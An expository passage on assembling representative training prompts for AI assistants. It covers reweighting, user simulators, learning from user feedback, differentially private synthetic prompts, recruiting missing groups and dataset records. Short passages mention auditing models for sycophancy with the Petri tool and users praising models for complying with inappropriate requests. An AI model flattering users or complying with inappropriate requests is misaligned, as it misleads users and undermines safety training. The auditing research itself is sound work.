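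Discarding surplus prompts would be a greater loss. For the 200 advice prompts to make up 14% of the set, the developer could keep only about 1,430 prompts. Adding prompts avoids both losses. Adding 6,000, of which 2,040 ask for advice, would bring the set to 16,000 and match the target. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of one cent per synthetic example, this would cost about $60.

Reweighting therefore makes most sense when the developer has some real requests of a rare kind and no reliable way to generate more. It can't restore a need that is missing from the prompts, because there is nothing to multiply. It also can't fill a gap within a category. If all 200 advice prompts are about diets and sleep, a weight of seven only gives the model more practice with those subjects.

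### Matching traffic or guaranteeing a minimum

The reweighted set matches the population exactly, but group B's distance from the set falls only from 0.48 to 0.36. Half of group B's requests are for health or family advice, compared with 14% of the reweighted set. Group A sends four fifths of the traffic, so its requests largely determine the population mix that the set is weighted to match.

A developer could instead give the two groups equal influence. This would put both at a distance of 0.225, which is better for group B but worse for group A, whose distance was 0.09 under the traffic target. Reaching this mix by reweighting would also give each advice prompt a weight of almost 14 and cut the effective sample size to about 2,300.

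In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple explains that it looks for popular prompts so that it can test its models on the requests most representative of real use. This is the usual reason for prioritizing common requests. Improving one helps many people at once, and nobody has to decide which groups deserve special treatment. But how often people make a request depends partly on how well the product already works. If an assistant handles Tamil badly, Tamil speakers may stop using it, which would reduce their share of the next training set.

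Researchers who study fairness start from the effect on each group. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, propose a test for synthetic data. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in usefulness for group $k$ when synthetic data replaces real data. The synthetic data passes if, for every pair of groups,

$$|\Delta_k-\Delta_s|\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. They worry that data which misrepresents a group could lead to worse treatment of its members, for example when doctors train on it.

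The test is limited for this purpose because a generator that makes the data equally worse for everyone still passes. The test also assumes that the real data is sound, so a synthetic copy of WildChat could pass even though WildChat has few requests from older people.

A minimum number of prompts per group addresses the second problem more directly. Suppose a group sends 0.1% of requests. A set of 100,000 prompts that follows traffic would include 100 from this group. Raising that to 1,000 would add 900 prompts, less than 1% of the set. But giving 200 groups the same minimum would take 200,000 prompts, twice the size of the whole set, so someone has to decide which groups qualify.

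The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier formula for the best mix of tasks already gives rare requests a larger share of the set than they have of traffic. If this group makes a distinct kind of request that is no harder than the others, the formula assigns it about 1% of the set, or 1,000 prompts. So a developer who cared only about the average user would choose roughly the same minimum. The case for a minimum is weaker if skills transfer well between groups.

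### Generators that write like users

A person or a model has to write any added prompts, and chat models write unlike most users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM, the simulator that came closest to real users on most measures in the realsim tests. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 English WildChat conversations, without giving the details. They then trained Llama 3 8B to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to end conversations, which most chat models playing users rarely do.

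UserLM's first messages had about as varied a vocabulary as real users' messages. An AI-text detector gave them an average score of 80% for seeming human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

The results from Naous and colleagues show that a more capable assistant is not reliably a better user simulator, but they don't support the stronger conclusion the researchers draw, that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o was much worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at staying in the user's role, but it did better on three of the six measures and worse on the other three. The larger of two Llama chat models had the same mixed record.

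They also tested how the choice of user simulator affects an assistant's results. GPT-4o helped simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did.

Realistic behaviour probably explains some of this drop, since UserLM spread information unevenly over the conversation and rephrased its requests. However, it also revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't meet requirements it never receives. UserLM also added demands that weren't in the task more often. Without real people doing the same tasks, the experiment can't show which score is closer to the one real users would produce.

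Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried a similar approach in 2026. They showed examples from WildChat to base models, which have had no post-training, and had them turn short descriptions into user prompts. A judge found these prompts much harder to tell from real ones than prompts written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers then gave one of the generators to Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model to look for bad behaviour.

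In audits for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, the judge compared Petri's conversations with real ones. It mistook Petri's first message for the real one 23% of the time without the generator and 47% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The generator didn't make whole conversations more convincing. The judge still noticed that the situations were harmful and that events escalated unnaturally.

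Neither project restores missing people. The probability of a prompt $x$ in a generated set is

$$P(x)=\sum_i P(i)\,P(x\mid i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of need $i$ and $P(x\mid i)$ is the probability that someone with that need would write $x$. A realistic generator improves the second factor. The developer still chooses the first, by deciding which tasks to give it. If nobody lists disputed inheritances in Jaffna, the generator will write convincing messages about everything else.

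Even the second factor describes the users in the training data. UserLM was trained on English WildChat conversations, so a request it writes for a 75-year-old will tend to sound like a WildChat user's. Naous and colleagues say UserLM imitates a general audience, and that people in the Middle East who speak English as a second language often phrase requests differently from Americans. They recommend working with real people to learn about particular groups.

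Some evidence suggests that base models can represent smaller groups better than this implies. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) asked base models open questions such as "Tell me about yourself" and collected the invented life stories. He then matched the stories to the demographics of people in Pew surveys and had the models answer the survey questions. Their answers came closer to the real distribution of opinions than those from earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups. But the surveys supplied the questions, so the results don't test whether a model can work out what each person would ask, as a prompt generator must.

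### Learning from users' corrections

A developer with a log of conversations can also learn from how users respond when an answer disappoints them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) present one way to do this, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. In about 27% of user messages in WildChat, the user revises an earlier request or comments on the answer, for example by asking for more detail.

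RLHI uses these messages in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites its disappointing answer to follow the user's comment, and preference tuning treats the rewrite as better than the original. The second also works for requests without a comment. One model summarises the user's preferences from earlier conversations, and another uses that summary to score 64 possible answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

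Both methods improved Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users, a model judge preferred the original Llama's answers to ChatGPT's old ones 32.5% of the time. This rose to 52.0% with rewrites and 51.3% with personal scoring. Scoring the answers without the summaries raised it to 47.9%, so most of the gain from personal scoring came from the general scoring model.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues also supports limiting how much each person contributes. They trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from ten users. The model trained on more users' conversations did better, and its advantage grew with the amount of data. This is rare direct evidence that the number of people who contribute to a dataset matters as well as its size.

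The method is itself biased towards frequent users. Jin and colleagues kept only people with enough conversations and meaningful feedback, which excludes anyone who tried the chatbot once and gave up. They also filtered the data for quality, because people sometimes give harmful or inconsistent feedback. Without this filter, the gain from rewrites fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

They wanted to remove signals "misaligned with common expectations", among others. A scoring model could treat a minority's preferences as such signals. Rewrites had to score at least as well as the original on the user's own preferences, which gives some protection, but they then went through a second quality filter.

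In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a stronger model to write two new answers to requests whose first answer had disappointed the user. One answer took the user's comment into account and the other started afresh. A scoring model scored the answer based on the comment higher only 19% of the time when the comment was left out of its input, and 48% of the time when it was included. A general filter can therefore reject an answer for doing what that user wanted.

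Liu and colleagues found that training on such corrections helped with the short questions in MT-Bench but not with the longer requests in WildBench. They also found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked the model for complying with inappropriate requests. A developer who simply rewards praised answers could therefore weaken the model's safety training.

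RLHI improves the answers to requests that people have already made. It can show that a model keeps misunderstanding an existing group of users, but it adds nothing for people whose requests aren't in the log.

### Synthetic prompts from private logs

Companies have far more varied requests than any public log, but they can't freely show them to raters or publish them. Differential privacy offers a way to generate prompts that reflect such a log while limiting what anyone can learn about a single entry. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two logs that differ by one entry, and let $M$ be the randomised process that turns a log into synthetic prompts. The process is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

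$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. With an $\varepsilon$ of 3, adding or removing an entry can make an outcome at most about 20 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 6, the limit rises to about 400 times.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied this to 180,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained a Llama model to write similar prompts, limiting how much each real prompt could change the model and adding random noise to every update. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, this kind of private fine-tuning produces the best text when there is enough data and computing power.

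The model wrote a million prompts, but their mix differed from that of the real ones. To correct this, Yu and colleagues sorted the synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters and counted how many real prompts were closest to each cluster. They added noise to the counts, then kept synthetic prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count. They needed about 574,000 synthetic prompts to end up with 180,000 at an $\varepsilon$ of 6, and about 743,000 at an $\varepsilon$ of 3.

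They then trained Llama 7B on several sets of 180,000 prompts, with GPT-3.5 Turbo writing all the answers. A GPT-4 judge compared each model with one trained on FLAN, a collection of older language-processing exercises.

| Training prompts | Wins against the FLAN model |
|---|---|
| Real prompts, no privacy | 68.9% |
| Private synthetic, matched to the real mix, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Private synthetic, matched to the real mix, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% |
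| Private synthetic, not matched, ε = 5.94 | 62.7% |

This comparison is unusually clean because the number of prompts and the answering model stayed the same. Roughly correcting the mix of synthetic prompts raised the average score by five points, to within about one point of the score for real prompts. The result supports both generating prompts and reweighting them. However, the test prompts came from the same English log, and an average score can't show whether any group did worse.

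The guarantee also covers only single prompts, not all of a person's prompts together. For someone with ten prompts in the log, the exponent can be ten times as large, and at an $\varepsilon$ of 3 the resulting bound of $e^{30}$ offers practically no protection. Limiting the number of prompts per person would strengthen the guarantee and reduce the influence of heavy users.

### Where the noise falls

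As in OpenAI's published statistics, noise of a fixed size distorts small counts most. The noise in the cluster counts had a standard deviation of 10, so the count for a cluster with 1,000 real prompts is usually off by about 1%. A cluster with ten prompts has roughly a 16% chance of disappearing and the same chance of at least doubling.

This noise makes the sizes of small clusters erratic but doesn't consistently shrink them. Other steps cause less balanced losses. Yu and colleagues first removed non-English prompts. They then built the clusters from synthetic prompts, so a need the generator never wrote about had no cluster, and real requests for it counted towards other clusters. If a cluster had too few synthetic prompts to match the real count, their procedure stopped and required more.

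The training step can erase a need entirely. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022) tested this with GPT-2 models, which are now very old. The researchers added reviews mentioning beautiful Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant to about 1.9 million real reviews, then counted how often the theme appeared in a synthetic set of similar size.

| Reviews with the theme in the original data | Synthetic, no privacy | Synthetic, ε = 4 |
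|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3,678 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 57,040 | 32,271 |

With privacy, a theme shared by 100 reviews vanished and one shared by 1,000 shrank by 99%, but one shared by 10,000 became more common than in the original. One would expect this steep change from adding the same amount of noise to every update. Each review can change the model only by a limited amount, so a theme needs many reviews for their combined effect to stand out from the noise.

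Newer methods still have difficulty with small groups. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt et al., 2026) uses articles about fictional creatures and recent news, so that models can't already know the facts. Each tested fact appeared in about 200 records or more. Ordinary synthetic text passed on much of this knowledge, but the leading private methods generally failed to, even at an $\varepsilon$ of 100. Common similarity tests had missed the problem because a text can match the style of the original without containing its facts.

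Liu and colleagues argue that no reasonable privacy setting should erase something found in hundreds of independent records. If they are right, current methods are at fault and better ones could keep more. A generator may also reproduce a kind of request more easily than a fact, since it can learn to produce questions about inheritance without learning the answers. But a useful Tamil prompt might name a particular law or family arrangement, and such details resemble the facts that current methods lost.

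Some systems deliberately leave out rare requests. The system in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) converts each user's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups texts with similar meanings into buckets and drops any bucket with too few texts. It then averages the lists in each remaining bucket, adds noise and turns each average back into text.

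Bao and colleagues call a text infrequent if fewer than $t$ texts, including itself, lie within a distance $r$ of it. Ordinary differential privacy doesn't rule out an output that resembles one person's unusual message, so they added a guarantee that limits the chance that any synthetic text comes close to an infrequent one. This protects people with rare illnesses well, but it also keeps their needs out of the training set.

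Apple already uses a similar rule for Genmoji, its feature for generating emoji. Devices whose owners have opted in send noisy answers about which terms their owners have used, and hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. For longer text, Apple sends representations of synthetic emails to participating devices. Each device reports, with noise, which one is closest to a few of its owner's recent emails. Apple then builds on the most popular choices, so a subject that few people write about is unlikely to be among them.

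Methods for generating synthetic data differ in how they affect minorities. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) studied private synthetic tables and found that one method brought the shares of small and large groups closer together, while another widened the gap. In both cases, the accuracy of models trained on the data tended to fall more, or vary more, for minorities. A prompt set can therefore contain the right number of requests from a group and still represent that group poorly.

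One possible correction is to train a separate generator for each group. Andrey and colleagues point out that this helps when a single generator is too simple to capture how groups differ. But each generator then learns from fewer records, so chance and privacy noise affect it more, especially for the smallest groups.

People with unusual requests may also get less privacy protection in practice. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a synthetic set reveals if a particular record was in the original data. Privacy noise made this much harder to tell overall, but it protected random records more than atypical ones. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage. The most exposed records changed from one method to another, so a developer can't identify them in advance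 by looking for unusual text.

A developer can keep a small group's needs from being lost in the noise by first collecting more of the group's requests. In the Van Gogh test, Van Gogh material was nearly absent with 1,000 examples and abundant with 10,000. Sampling the group's requests over ten months instead of one could have a similar effect, provided the extra requests come from new people. If they come from the same people, each person's privacy protection weakens.

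### Recruiting the people who are missing

People who never use the product can't appear in its log, however the developer processes it. PRISM and Community Alignment show that researchers can recruit people across several countries. To collect training prompts, the developer would ask recruits for requests they actually have and keep the recruits' wording.

Prompts can be inexpensive to write. The African-language requests in INJONGO cost between about 49 and 89 cents each. At that price, 1,000 requests from each of 100 groups would cost between $49,000 and $89,000. Finding people who don't use chatbots, translating instructions and checking the results would add to that cost, perhaps a great deal for groups with little internet access.

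How people are paid affects what they write. Paying per prompt rewards someone who submits 300 quick prompts, while paying for time and limiting the number of prompts per person spreads the work more widely. A flat international rate such as PRISM's £9 an hour is attractive in some countries and below the minimum wage in others, so it will draw different kinds of people in each. Volunteers cost less, but a language's data can then depend heavily on one enthusiast, as happened in the Aya project.

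Consent has to cover more than the person typing. A woman who asks whether to go home after her father's stroke also reveals his illness and her brothers' wishes. She can agree to share her own words, but her family hasn't agreed. A developer can replace identifying details and let her check the edited version before anyone else sees it. She should also have time to withdraw it before training starts, because deleting a prompt from a dataset doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

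Ownership of the prompts is harder to settle. WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in return for a licence to publish their conversations, and companies may offer similar terms. A one-off payment is simple, but contributors then have no say if another developer reuses their prompts for a purpose they dislike. A licence that limits reuse gives them more control but makes the dataset less useful to others. For a language with few speakers, one contributor's consent also doesn't establish what the rest of the community would accept.

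Someone must also decide how many people to recruit from each group. If the developer sets the quotas, it can choose groups that are easy to reach. Census categories are more neutral, but they may omit differences that affect what people ask, such as whether someone cares for a relative. A quota of 1,000 Tamil speakers could be filled entirely by engineering students in Chennai, who would ask few questions about inheritance disputes in Jaffna.

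Finer quotas soon become unmanageable. Ten languages, two genders and four age bands make 80 combinations, or 80,000 prompts at 1,000 each, even without including disability or income. A practical compromise is to set broad quotas from official statistics and let organisations that work with neglected groups propose more. The developer should disclose who made these choices, since these organisations can also overlook people.

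### A record of where prompts came from

Later developers can correct a dataset only if they know how its makers assembled it. Besides labelling who or what wrote each prompt, the makers could publish a short record of the whole set. The entries below describe a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts for an assistant in Sri Lanka.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reference population | All adults in Sri Lanka, including people who don't use chatbots |
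| Origin | 5,000 real-user, 2,000 contributed and 3,000 synthetic prompts |
| People | 2,150, with no more than 20 prompts each |
| Recruitment | Log users opted in, and contributors received an hourly wage |
| Seeds | 40 types of legal and family dispute, listed by lawyers in Jaffna and Colombo |
| Changes by models | Names and addresses replaced in 900 prompts |
| Share passing the filters | English 83%, Sinhala 71%, Tamil 58% |
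| Weights | Tamil prompts count double, effective sample size 8,900 |
| Privacy | Opt-in consent for release, no differential privacy |
| Known gaps | Nobody under 18, and few people who can't read |

The pass rates may be the most useful line, because they would show that the filters remove 42% of the Tamil prompts, 29% of the Sinhala ones and 17% of the English ones. A later developer could then look for the discarded Tamil prompts before paying anyone to write new ones.

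A detailed record can also expose people. If it lists three contributors from one village, their neighbours may be able to guess who they are. Dataset makers can merge or round the smallest counts, as long as they say so.
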